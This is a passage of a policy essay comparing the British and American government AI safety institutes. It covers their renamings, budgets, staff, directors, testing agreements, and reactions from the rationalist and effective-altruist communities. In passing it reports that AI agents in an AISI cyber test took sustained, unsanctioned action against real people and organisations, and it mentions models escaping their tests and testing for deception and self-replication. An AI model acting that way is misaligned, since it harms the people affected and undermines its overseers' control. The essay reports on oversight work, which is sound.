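These decisions are stronger evidence that the institute can last than keeping its name would have been. Labour could have quietly let Sunak's promise of steady funding lapse, and Burnham, who seems to have had little interest in AI when he took office, could have left the institute where it was. But no British government has yet tried to close AISI or cut it sharply, so nobody knows how it would fare under a hostile minister.

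### The American institute under Biden

Biden's administration set up the US institute inside NIST, the standards agency, within days of his executive order on AI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* describes the institute's original mission as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. Like AISI, it could not compel a company to do anything.

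Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy and took the post in February 2024. Elham Tabassi became chief technology officer. In April the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, announced five more senior appointments, which FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* listed:

| Person | Came from | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, and earlier OpenAI | Head of AI safety |
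| Mara Quintero Campbell | Commerce Department | Chief of staff and acting chief operating officer |
| Adam Russell | University of Southern California | Chief vision officer |
| Rob Reich | Stanford University | Senior adviser |
| Mark Latonero | White House science office | Head of international engagement |

Like Geoffrey Irving in Britain, Christiano was a researcher any AI company would have wanted to hire. He had already sat on the British Taskforce's advisory board. His job at the American institute was to design and run tests of the models that raised the greatest national security concerns. His appointment, about two months after Irving's, counts against the claim that governments cannot attract technical experts. The other four hires were two academics and two administration officials, though this list covers only the leadership.

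The American institute's larger weakness was money. Congress gave it $10 million in March 2024. According to Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024), NIST was short of cash and asking for $65 million to carry out the main parts of the executive order. Congressional budget-writers responded to the administration's requests with cuts. At AISI's top salary of roughly $195,000, $10 million would pay about 50 people, with nothing left for computing, pensions or rent. NIST may have covered some costs from its general budget, but a body of this size could not have copied the British approach of hiring quickly and testing everything.

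Kelly's institute organised a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities, unions and charities. In August 2024, within a year of its founding and with a fraction of the British institute's funding, it signed agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

### The first months under Trump

Trump took office on 20 January 2025. His administration soon revoked Biden's order and dropped plans to send the institute's staff to the Paris summit. Kelly left in early February. CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported that nobody knew what the new government planned for the institute, although Kelly wrote that its future was bright.

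The most serious threat to the American institute came on Trump's first day, when the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, who are mostly recent recruits and much easier to dismiss than other civil servants. In his Hyperdimensional essay *On the US AI Safety Institute*, the policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out that almost everyone at the institute was probationary, so the suggestion could have ended it. The personnel office later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived the threat. The suggestion does not appear to have been aimed at the institute. New bodies are fragile because their staff have not yet earned civil service protections, and AISI's 24-month appointments leave it open to a similar threat.

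Ball, who wanted a light touch on regulation, argued for keeping the institute and giving it more money. He gave several reasons:

1. Measuring whether an AI system could help a determined criminal cause a catastrophe is plainly a job for government.
2. If Trump closed the institute, he would soon have to rebuild the same capability somewhere else.
3. Many people in Washington believed that the institute worked on making AI "woke" or censoring it, but Ball knew of no institute publication that fitted the description. Its staff mostly worried about catastrophic risks. Work on bias and misinformation belonged to NIST, its parent.

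He blamed the confusion on Biden's officials, who had used "AI safety" for everything from algorithmic bias to human extinction. Once Republicans associated the phrase with algorithmic bias, it became a liability for people working on extinction risk.

### June 2025: a new name and much the same job

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

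If Ball was right about what the institute did, Lutnick was complaining about work it had not done. It had no power to regulate, and its best-known publications were tests of models, done with the developers' agreement. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded that the institute's primary role looked "more or less the same".

The Commerce Department's list of tasks mostly supports that reading. The renamed institute would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, write guidance and work with other agencies. The list also put new emphasis on assessing "adversary" AI systems, looking for backdoors and hidden foreign influence in them, tracking international competition, and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The last task makes the institute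 an advocate, at least abroad, for the companies whose models it tests.

Two critics thought the change went deeper. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected to the institute's new description as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which she thought abandoned a mission of working with universities and civil society as well as companies. FedScoop, however, had treated the role as one the institute already had. Oduro's own account suggests that civil society never had a strong position, even while Biden was still president. At the first planning workshop in November 2023, she asked NIST to address bias and discrimination in every working group. NIST did not, and it turned the proposed Society and Technology group into a Safety and Security group before Biden left office.

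Rachovitsa gave more concrete evidence, reporting that NIST had told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. She also criticised the new remit's focus on "demonstrable risks", which in her view treats social and psychological harms as hypothetical, although researchers have documented some of them. She quoted the director of South Korea's institute, who said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The focus on demonstrable risks could also displace research on loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens. None of the tasks listed in June 2025 mentions loss of control.

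International cooperation suffered for a time. Britain and the United States had proposed renaming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links about ten such bodies, and the other members refused. According to Rachovitsa, the United States then stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped lead both. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States has not left, and NIST has since publicised the network's list of good testing practices.

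### What the US institute did next

The testing agreements continued after the change of president. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing details of continuing work with both the British and the American bodies. Additions in May 2026 brought the number of developers with US government agreements to five under Trump, up from two under Biden.

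The American institute's priorities moved towards trade and rivalry with China. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Evaluation serves several of these aims, but none of them is to find out whether an American model is dangerous.

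Its published assessments followed the same pattern. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, three Chinese models whose developers had released their weights or were about to. Its two joint reports with AISI under Biden had covered unreleased American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute may still have been testing American models, since its agreements with their developers remained in force, but outsiders learned less about them. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the institute had revealed little about how it evaluates language models.

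The Kimi K3 assessment is the best evidence that the American staff could still work quickly and cooperate with the British. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still to come, so the two institutes apparently finished a joint test of the model's hacking skills within 11 days. They found that it trailed the leading American models. The institutes also tested some of the same Chinese models, so each could check the other's results to some extent.

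The institute also produced work that will stay current longer than test results. A report from NIST (2026) describes the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release, based on a review of research and three workshops that the institute held in 2025. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on field studies and tracking incidents. The institute also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems before agencies use them.

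### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns as director of CAISI and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the White House had discovered that Burns used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was then in dispute. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him about a week later and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The administration gave no reason for Fall's departure.

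The removal of Burns bears on the claim that governments cannot use technical experts. Most of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, and Britain accepted this when it hired Irving and Leung. If the *Post* was right, the White House treated similar experience as a reason to dismiss Burns. A government that does this during a dispute with a leading developer reduces the number of experts it can hire.

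The institute was also losing influence inside the government. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities found with AI. NDTV reported that the Commerce Department would take part but that the institute was not on the list of participants, although testing models for hacking skills was one of its main jobs.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce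 Department had made the move necessary.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story of 8 November, described a looser arrangement. Two anonymous former officials said that the White House had asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that political appointees might soften or suppress the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that the administration was treating decisions about model safety as national security matters, which would keep them secret and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

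Britain had moved its institute closer to the head of government three months earlier, and the same worry applies there. So far, the two bodies have differed in what they have published since. After its move, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Few bodies trying to spare their government embarrassment would publish that.

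The US institute seems to have gone the other way. In August, Congress began asking why the institute had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The Associated Press wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research, but this is slightly too strong, because NIST has announced new guidance from the institute since its latest renaming. The guidance covers preparing for and responding to incidents while developers train and evaluate AI systems. It is useful after a summer in which models escaped their tests, and it comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the institute's list of tasks. The assessments of named models do appear to have stopped, with none evident since the summer's.

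### The third name and the $10 million

On 29 September 2026, after a lunch with technology executives, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that researchers already use the word for AI that surpasses people at every mental task, which no current system does. The US institute therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was still CAISI when it assessed Kimi K3 in July, and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October, so the change came in late September or early October, about a month before the Associated Press story in November.

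This renaming changed almost nothing but the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 task list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The budget figure is also roughly correct. The Associated Press (2026) repeated on 30 November that the American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. Congress gave it the same sum in March 2024, so its budget has not visibly increased in more than two years, while the number of companies with testing agreements has more than doubled. At the exchange rate *The New York Times* used in May 2026, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, which makes the American budget closer to one-ninth of the British one. Neither comparison includes the extra £120 million. If Britain spends that over three years, its institute will have about 14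 times as much money as the American one, although far fewer of the models are built in Britain.

### Lost capacity or lost vocabulary?

Staff, money, agreements and published work show more clearly than a change of name whether an institute can still do its job. The American record lacks the most useful number, headcount. The Associated Press reported departures from the US institute but did not give one.

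| | Britain, to February 2025 | Britain, since | US, to June 2025 | US, since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | over 30 (May 2024) | over 100 (mid-2026) | — | — |
| Money | Taskforce's initial £100 million, partly for other work | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million (2024) | about $10 million a year |
| Agreements with developers | voluntary promises, unevenly kept | government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Google DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic | also Google, Microsoft and xAI |
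| Tests | 16 models by November 2024 | over 30 models by late 2025 | two published jointly with Britain | three assessments of Chinese models in 2026, one with Britain |
| Director | Ollie Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim), then Henry de Zoete and Burnikell | Elizabeth Kelly, to February 2025 | Collin Burns, Chris Fall, Arvind Raman (acting) |

In Britain, the renaming removed some vocabulary and one area of research, and the institute's technical staff, the simplest measure of its capacity, more than tripled. That growth began before Labour came to power, so neither the party nor the new name explains all of it. But a government that meant to wind the institute down would not have hired 70 more specialists.

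The American case is less clear. Lutnick's renaming of the institute in June 2025 did little measurable damage. Its agreements with developers continued and later multiplied, its budget stayed at the level Congress had set under Biden, and most of its tasks carried over. The institute weakened in 2026, when it lost two directors in about three months and stopped publishing assessments. Removing the word "safety" from the institutes' names was a poor sign of decline, since it came a year before most of the American trouble and no such trouble followed in Britain.

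Some of the lost American capacity may have moved to the White House. By the autumn of 2026 the administration wanted American testers to see new models before AISI did, and its framework for testing them before release included the US institute. The administration presumably values the tests, but outsiders can't judge their quality while the results stay private, and their independence now depends on officials who answer to the president. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, told the Associated Press that the purpose of government testing had become unclear because the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. A company can limit those evaluators' access or drop them.

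The American institute faced a harder test than the British one. Labour had supported AISI before it took power, whereas Trump took office promising to undo Biden's AI policy, and his commerce secretary accused the institute's predecessors of censorship. The American institute still survived with its agreements intact, which is some evidence that governments do not simply discard technical capacity when power changes hands. Ball's second argument may explain why: an administration that had closed the institute in early 2025 would have needed another one by the following spring, when Mythos appeared.

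Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants Congress to make the institute a permanent unit of NIST, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. That law would make it harder for a president to abolish the institute, but it would not by itself have kept Burns in his job, raised the budget above $10 million or made anyone publish the missing reports.

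## What explains the British result, and have other countries repeated it?

The British institute has a much larger budget than the American one and has published far more tests. Most of the people who have explained the difference worked on the British side, so they tend to credit decisions they helped make.

Herbie Bradley, a former member of the institute's technical staff who helped set it up, attributed its success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent" in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA. These causes are hard to separate because they usually occur together. A prime minister's interest brings money, money and freedom make hiring easier, and success brings more of each. Looking back on his time as chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that officials who use unusual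 freedom to get results tend to receive more of it. The institute's present budget is therefore partly a result of its success, so its first year or two are a better guide to the causes.

Bradley's list also leaves out some possible explanations. Britain had a summit to prepare for, it had Google DeepMind and GCHQ, and it gave the institute a job that required little of companies. Each explanation can be checked against other countries or other British projects.

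| Possible main cause | What other cases should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| A prime minister's personal backing | Similar British projects stall without it |
| A summit deadline | Countries that host summits quickly build strong institutes |
| Recruits from the AI safety community | Governments that hire from it do well, and those that cannot do badly |
| A task that asked little of companies | Institutes without legal powers get early access to models |
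| Google DeepMind and the security agencies | Countries with similar assets get similar results |
| Money | Results rise with budgets |

### Typical in form, unusual in size

Other governments soon set up similar bodies. The international network of institutes had ten members when it first met in November 2024, which CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) listed as nine countries and the European Union. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* classed the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical institutions inside government. Time wrote that the United States, Singapore and Japan had emulated Britain, though this slightly overstates Britain's influence on Singapore, whose institute grew out of a centre that opened in 2022, before the Taskforce existed.

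| Body | Staff | Money | First published test | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | over 100 technical (mid-2026) | £66 million a year | May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by agreement |
| United States | — | about $10 million a year | November 2024, with Britain | agreements with five developers |
| EU AI Office | — | €46.5 million to set up | none by September 2024 | legal powers, but over models on the EU market |
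| Japan | about 23 | unclear | none by September 2024 | not given Mythos Preview |
| Singapore | — | S$10 million a year | had tested a frontier model by September 2024 | not given Mythos Preview |

Several of these entries come from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which gives no headcounts and describes the network as of September 2024. The network has run joint tests since then, so the smaller institutes have probably done more than the table shows. The Mythos entries are more recent. The New York Times reported that in April 2026 the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test the model.

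Canada, Australia, South Korea, the United States and Singapore copied the British institute's form and name, but they have budgeted far less for theirs. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia A$29.9 million over four. South Korea planned to spend between 10 and 20 billion won a year. These budgets, and those of the American and Singaporean institutes, each come to between £4 million and £10 million a year. Britain spends more than six times the top of that range.

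Money cannot be the whole explanation, because early results did not follow budgets. The EU AI Office's starting budget was about five times what the American institute received for a year. Yet by early September 2024, 104 days after its launch, the Office had hired neither a head of AI safety nor a chief scientist. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano 74 days after naming its director, and the British Taskforce had announced its first research leaders 81 days after Hogarth's appointment. The Centre for Future Generations, which made these counts, started them when each body named its leaders, so they leave out Britain's slow first two months. When it counted instead from the date each government announced and funded its body, the EU was even further behind.

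A large budget matters more after the first hires. Britain's institute could test 16 models in its first year because it could pay for the staff and computing. A government with £5 million a year can hire one outstanding researcher, but it has to choose a few models to test.

### Did it help to ask little of companies?

Britain had preferred light rules for AI for years before it founded the institute. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) traced this preference through three prime ministers in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. They noted that in 2023 the government again declined to regulate the companies developing frontier models, while the EU was preparing to do so. An institute that only asks for cooperation is easier to found than a regulator. In the ChinaTalk episode *Matt Clifford*, the host, Jordan Schneider, made a similar complaint about the Bletchley summit to Clifford, who had helped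 to run it. Schneider said that getting governments to agree that a new technology was important was the easy part, and that Clifford's successors would have to agree on limits. Clifford thought the criticism was fair.

The EU AI Office was the only member of the group with regulatory powers and also the slowest to hire, which seems to support this explanation. But it also had a broader job than the British institute, and it grew out of older European work on AI rules, with the safety role added later. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's website, described evaluation as an addition to the office's main job as a regulator. Growing out of older work does not by itself make an institute slow, since Singapore also built on an existing body and had tested a frontier model by September 2024. The most likely cause of the delay is that the office had to write and enforce a large law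 while it recruited testers. The European case offers little evidence that companies refused to deal with a regulator.

The other institutes demand as little of companies as Britain's does. Japan's has no power to compel anyone, and it did not get access to Mythos. A voluntary arrangement may have been necessary for companies to cooperate so early, but it cannot explain why they chose the British institute.

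The British tests also helped companies. CEPA reported that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the release. This is a more specific example of what testing achieves than ministers have given. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the institute because its work was the best, not because it was first. The organisation called this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that skill led to access. If so, the quality of the first recruits mattered more than how modest the task was.

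### DeepMind, the spies and the summit

Clifford thought Google DeepMind had mattered a great deal, because ministers and officials could talk directly to Demis Hassabis and his team. The institute could also hire from the company, as it did with Irving, and CEPA credited such recruits with helping to build companies' trust.

Bradley put more weight on intelligence sharing. He called the institute's partnership with the American government "very robust" and traced it to the Five Eyes, an alliance in which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share secrets. In an interview quoted in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Sense on Security* in February 2025, he had urged the institute to use the alliance to help protect the data centres where companies train and run AI.

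However, Canada and Australia belong to the same alliance, and neither received Mythos. The United States has most of the leading AI companies and the largest intelligence agencies in the alliance, yet its institute has a fraction of the British budget. The White House's request of September 2026 also suggests that the partnership was weaker than Bradley thought.

British assets also fall short as an explanation because they are old. Hassabis and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, and GCHQ is much older, yet for years British governments did nothing of this kind. These assets help explain why an institute could work in London, but not why it began in 2023. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is part of the answer, but every government saw ChatGPT.

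The summit may explain the timing better. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI and led the institute's creation, called the summit a "forcing function", meaning a fixed public occasion for which officials must have something ready. Hashemi interviewed him for *How to make government work* in early 2026, before de Zoete became the institute's director. With foreign leaders coming to a prime minister's event, de Zoete said, "We just had to make it work." He thought ministers could do the same for a dull subject such as potholes if they set several deadlines and came back to it every week.

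Two other summit hosts give a rough test of de Zoete's theory that summits push governments to act. South Korea held the second summit in May 2024 and opened its institute that November, planning for at least 30 staff. France created a national institute on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Both dates fit the theory, but neither country built anything as large as the British institute, which suggests that a deadline mainly affects when a government acts rather than how much it does.

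The idea of a British AI summit also predated Sunak. Ritchie and colleagues recalled that in 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019. No government held one until 2023, when Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety rather than ethics.

### What Sunak could do that other leaders could not

Several independent accounts suggest that Sunak was central to the British result. ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, called him the "driving force" behind the summit in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, which it wrote when he wanted to advise Anthropic. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, described the invitation to world leaders as a big play that voters were unlikely to notice. According to Time, which cited two people who knew about the meeting, Sunak surprised the heads of OpenAI,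 Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May 2023 by turning a polite conversation about the economy towards the dangers of AI. The three companies' promises of access came out of that meeting.

A British prime minister with a majority also has more control over government spending than an American president. Sunak could promise his institute funding for years ahead, while Biden's depended on annual appropriations from Congress. The two leaders may therefore have differed less in enthusiasm than in their power to act on it. Clifford said Sunak believed Britain was small and nimble enough to act in a way that other likely AI powers could not.

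Comparing countries cannot settle how much the prime minister mattered, because nobody has a good measure of how much a leader cares. Projects within Britain are easier to compare because they share a civil service, laws and pay scales.

### Other attempts by the same state

Ministers modelled their AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which also had the prime minister's backing and a deadline that nobody could ignore. In *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, an account of a year spent working on AI policy, mostly in DSIT, Westgarth added a less well-known reason for the Vaccine Taskforce's speed. It brought people from finance, hiring and law into one forum so that they could settle a question together.

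The Government Digital Service, an older case, began in 2011 and replaced hundreds of separate official websites with GOV.UK. It also hired technical staff from outside government. De Zoete sat on its advisory board for three years, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, so at least one of the institute's founders knew how such a unit worked.

Clifford chaired a third body of this kind, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science and is modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA. One of its leaders told the UK Parliament that people had doubted whether it would be flexible or could attract good researchers. People later had the same doubts about the institute. Clifford said that both bodies had recruited successfully because they had removed many of the usual frictions of government, either by having a narrow purpose or by escaping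 some of the normal rules. When Schneider pointed out that he had the benefit of new organisations, political protection and funding, Clifford replied, "I'm playing on easy mode!" He was less sure that anyone could do the same for the pension system.

These examples show that the British state can repeat the success, but they are a biased sample. Ministers modelled the institute on the Vaccine Taskforce because it had worked, and people who write about government remember the units that succeeded.

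Westgarth worked on AI in the same department that had created the institute, but his own projects had to go through a long approval process. By his count, a project costing more than about £5 million would probably need approval from up to nine people or bodies, from the official's own director to the Treasury and 10 Downing Street. One project, OpenBind, brought together Britain's national synchrotron, Oxford laboratories, the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs and the Nobel laureate David Baker to produce data on how molecules bind to proteins. Officials spent months asking why the government had not held an open competition and whether the grant broke the rules on subsidies. Westgarth thought some of the questions improved the project, but that a near-certain success should not have been so hard to fund.

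The institute was a stranger and riskier idea than OpenBind, and it cost far more than £5 million. The clearest difference is that the prime minister had already announced the institute, so its founders presumably started with the hardest approvals. Deadlines helped Westgarth too. His team got a fellowship for AI in science approved by offering it to ministers who needed something to announce at London Tech Week.

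A prime minister's support is not always enough, though. When Starmer's government adopted a plan with fifty recommendations on AI, ministers asked other agencies how they would help. Westgarth saw one agency's reply, which in effect answered every recommendation with a promise to continue its existing programme. He thought officials had learned that ministers and their priorities change too often to be worth following. Sunak's support was more effective partly because he concentrated it on one body and one date. That kind of attention is scarce. When Burnham set up his own AI taskforce in 2026, Centre for British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* warned him not to waste it, because few bodies have a prime minister's backing and work across departments.

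A prime minister's support also ends when he leaves office. Sunak's government had promised Britain a very large supercomputer as well as an institute, both through the same department. Labour withdrew the supercomputer's funding in August 2024, a month after winning the election, and revived the project only the following year. The supercomputer was arguably easier to justify, since most scientists want more computing power, but it would have cost many times more than the institute, and most of the money was still unspent. By then the institute had more than 30 researchers and had produced test results. Being cheap and already at work probably protected it better than its link to Sunak could have.

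The best-supported explanation is therefore that several factors helped in turn. Sunak's backing got the institute past the approvals, and the summit stopped its founders from spending a year on planning. The money let it grow, and its early results gave Labour a reason to keep it. Another country could copy each step, but its leader would need similar control of the budget, and it would need people to hire. In Britain, many of those people came from the community that doubted governments.

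### Borrowed expertise

The institute recruited many of its early staff from AI safety, a field that rationalists and effective altruists had helped build outside government. Two of the Taskforce's partners, ARC Evals (now METR) and Apollo Research, came out of the same field.

The community had supplied many of the ideas too. Clifford travelled to Beijing before the summit and found that Chinese researchers' list of AI risks was much like one in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, even including systems that copy themselves. He did not know how much of the similarity came from direct influence. Self-replication was also on the British institute's first list of tests.

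A sceptic can say that all this proves little about government. The British state contributed salaries and an office in Westminster, and skilled people did there what they had been doing before. If nobody had spent a decade building the field outside government, Hogarth would have found few people to hire. The recruits were also unusual in accepting much lower pay because they believed the danger was serious. A department that needs accountants or software engineers cannot count on that. In a talk recorded by AI Engineer (2026), a member of the prime minister's data science team put the pay gap for the government's digital specialists at 35%.

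Irving conceded part of this. He wrote that the institute sometimes does good work because it is inside the British government, and sometimes because it is "an independent research org full of talented people". A research charity could have done some of the work equally well, including much of the alignment research, but it could not have drawn on secret knowledge of biological weapons or advised on the wording of the companies' safety commitments at the Seoul summit, as Irving did in his first days at the institute.

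The reply is that hiring such people is itself state capacity. Governments have always depended on finding people who can do the work. The Vaccine Taskforce, for example, bought vaccines that others had invented. The AI safety community was available to other governments too. The US government recruited Christiano from it, while the EU AI Office was slow to find anyone. If recruiting from it were easy, the results would have differed less.

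Britain had already set up one AI institute badly. In 2015 the government helped a group of leading universities to found the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science and later AI. According to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a critical essay that relies heavily on unnamed insiders, academics kept their university posts and often worked at the institute no more than a couple of days a week. A former employee called it "a set of sole traders" with little reason to collaborate. Some academics reportedly used it as a coffee room. The Turing Institute had public money, access to Britain's best universities and an eight-year head start on the AI Safety Institute, but it lacked full-time experts of its own with a shared job to do.

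AISI began in a similar way, with Gal and Krueger still attached to their universities, but it soon hired leaders such as Irving and Leung who had left their previous employers. They then changed some of the plans. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave the under-funded work of coordination as a reason to join. He had expected to set technical research aside to advise policymakers, but later called that "a bad take" because he found far more room for independent research than he had imagined from inside an AI company. By then the institute was developing its own expertise as well as bringing it in from outside.

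The sceptic's argument is stronger for the rest of the civil service. Gilbert, a former head of AI in government, told Computing (*Government tech plans at risk from lack of civil service talent*) that suppliers sometimes charge multiples of the real cost because officials cannot tell what a project should cost. She wanted departments to hire people who had built such systems. The institute has employed such people since 2023, but most departments still lack them.

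Experts borrowed from elsewhere also go home. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton, who runs a company that would benefit from such a bet, argued that people who come from American AI companies for a tour of duty can later strengthen British start-ups. But Bradley, one of the best-known examples, is founding his company in San Francisco, and Irving, another, left for family reasons to start a non-profit in the same region. In his farewell essay, Irving invited experienced research directors to apply for his job.

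## Did rationalists and effective altruists change their minds?

Few rationalists or effective altruists have written that the UK AI Safety Institute changed their view of what governments can do. Several revised their expectations in 2023, but they mostly credited the wider response to ChatGPT, which included warnings from famous scientists, President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit. Others who welcomed these events said they had already expected governments to act. Only one commenter based an argument on the institute, and that argument was meant to persuade other people to reconsider their views.

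### A cover for building AI faster?

In June 2023, Hillebrandt's LessWrong post *UK PM* (2023) urged readers to see the Taskforce's £100 million (about $125 million) as an opportunity. Ministers had promised to build up British AI as well as make it safe. Hillebrandt wanted people to publish articles praising the safety spending, to make it harder for ministers to spend the money on anything else.

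One commenter answered that Britain seemed to be joining an arms race and that its talk of safety was "straightforward safety-washing". Another suspected that officials meant safety for commercial purposes and might spend much of the money on building a model. Some effective altruists had read the original announcement the same way. *The UK government has recently made some big investments in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the money was more likely to advance AI than to make it safer, because the government was also spending £900 million on computing. The only person to reply was somewhat reassured that the sum was too small to make Britain a major player.

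Hillebrandt defended the Taskforce by pointing to Hogarth's public record. Hogarth had signed a petition to pause AI development and had warned in the *Financial Times* that unregulated AI could destroy the human race. He had also proposed that governments question AI executives under oath and turn the leading companies into something like CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together. A reader who checked Hogarth's annual *State of AI* report found 10 to 15 LessWrong posts among its sources on safety. Hillebrandt added that even if the Taskforce did speed up AI, its budget was tiny beside the $21 billion (about 0.6%) that investors had put into the leading companies that year.

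The commenter who had complained of safety-washing conceded that the names were "at least a bit of an update" but warned against relying on them. People who fear AI, this commenter argued, might join a harmful project for several reasons:

- to gain influence that they can use later;
- to limit the damage from inside;
- because they think that speeding AI up slightly is the best policy politicians will accept;
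- because they think that faster progress is safer, since it leaves other people less time to do harm.

Another reader pointed out that Sam Altman had shown the same awareness of the danger before leading OpenAI.

The warning was reasonable, since a chairman's beliefs do not determine what his organisation does. But the Taskforce's later history mostly supports Hillebrandt. The sceptics described the April plan accurately, but ministers were already shifting its focus to safety.

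### "The pessimists were wrong"

Matthew Barnett, who had earlier criticised Yudkowsky's account of the Bank of Japan, made the best-known case for this view in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett 2023), published on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. He argued against "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". One of his examples of this assumption was a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people and the public soon loses interest. Another was Yudkowsky's 2017 claim that no "fire alarm" would ever make it common knowledge that it was time to act on AI.

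Barnett thought 2023 had shown the assumption to be false. He cited Biden's order, the summit, a congressional hearing, the scientists' statement on extinction and the open letter calling for a pause. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless, and he thought impressive new language models had prompted it more than lobbying by effective altruists had. He did not cite the British institute, which Sunak had announced six days earlier. He also did not present himself as having changed his mind, since he had been predicting broad regulation for more than a year.

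He advised worrying less about whether governments would regulate AI and more about whether they would do it well. He gave the example of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, in which Congress banned people from breaking copy protection even when the copying itself was legal. Critics say the law discouraged research on cryptography.

In the discussion of Barnett's essay, a commenter called JWS blamed the pessimism on the libertarian politics of Bay Area rationalists, their distaste for political argument, and a belief that AI would improve too suddenly for governments to matter. Barnett replied that he broadly shared the libertarian bias, but that it had led him to expect the opposite. He argued that governments usually regulate frightening new technologies, though often thoughtlessly. This is a good correction, because someone who thinks officials are clumsy and meddlesome has little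 reason to expect them to do nothing.

Barnett had asked whether policymakers might ignore the danger that AI systems deceive people, or might feel reassured by superficial tests. On 7 November a commenter called SammyDMartin cited the institute as evidence against both possibilities. SammyDMartin considered the first "empirically falsified", because the institute planned to test for deception before anyone had evidence of a model that behaved well only to hide different aims. The commenter thought the second was close to falsified too, because the institute also planned to work with Apollo Research, whose staff took such dangers very seriously.

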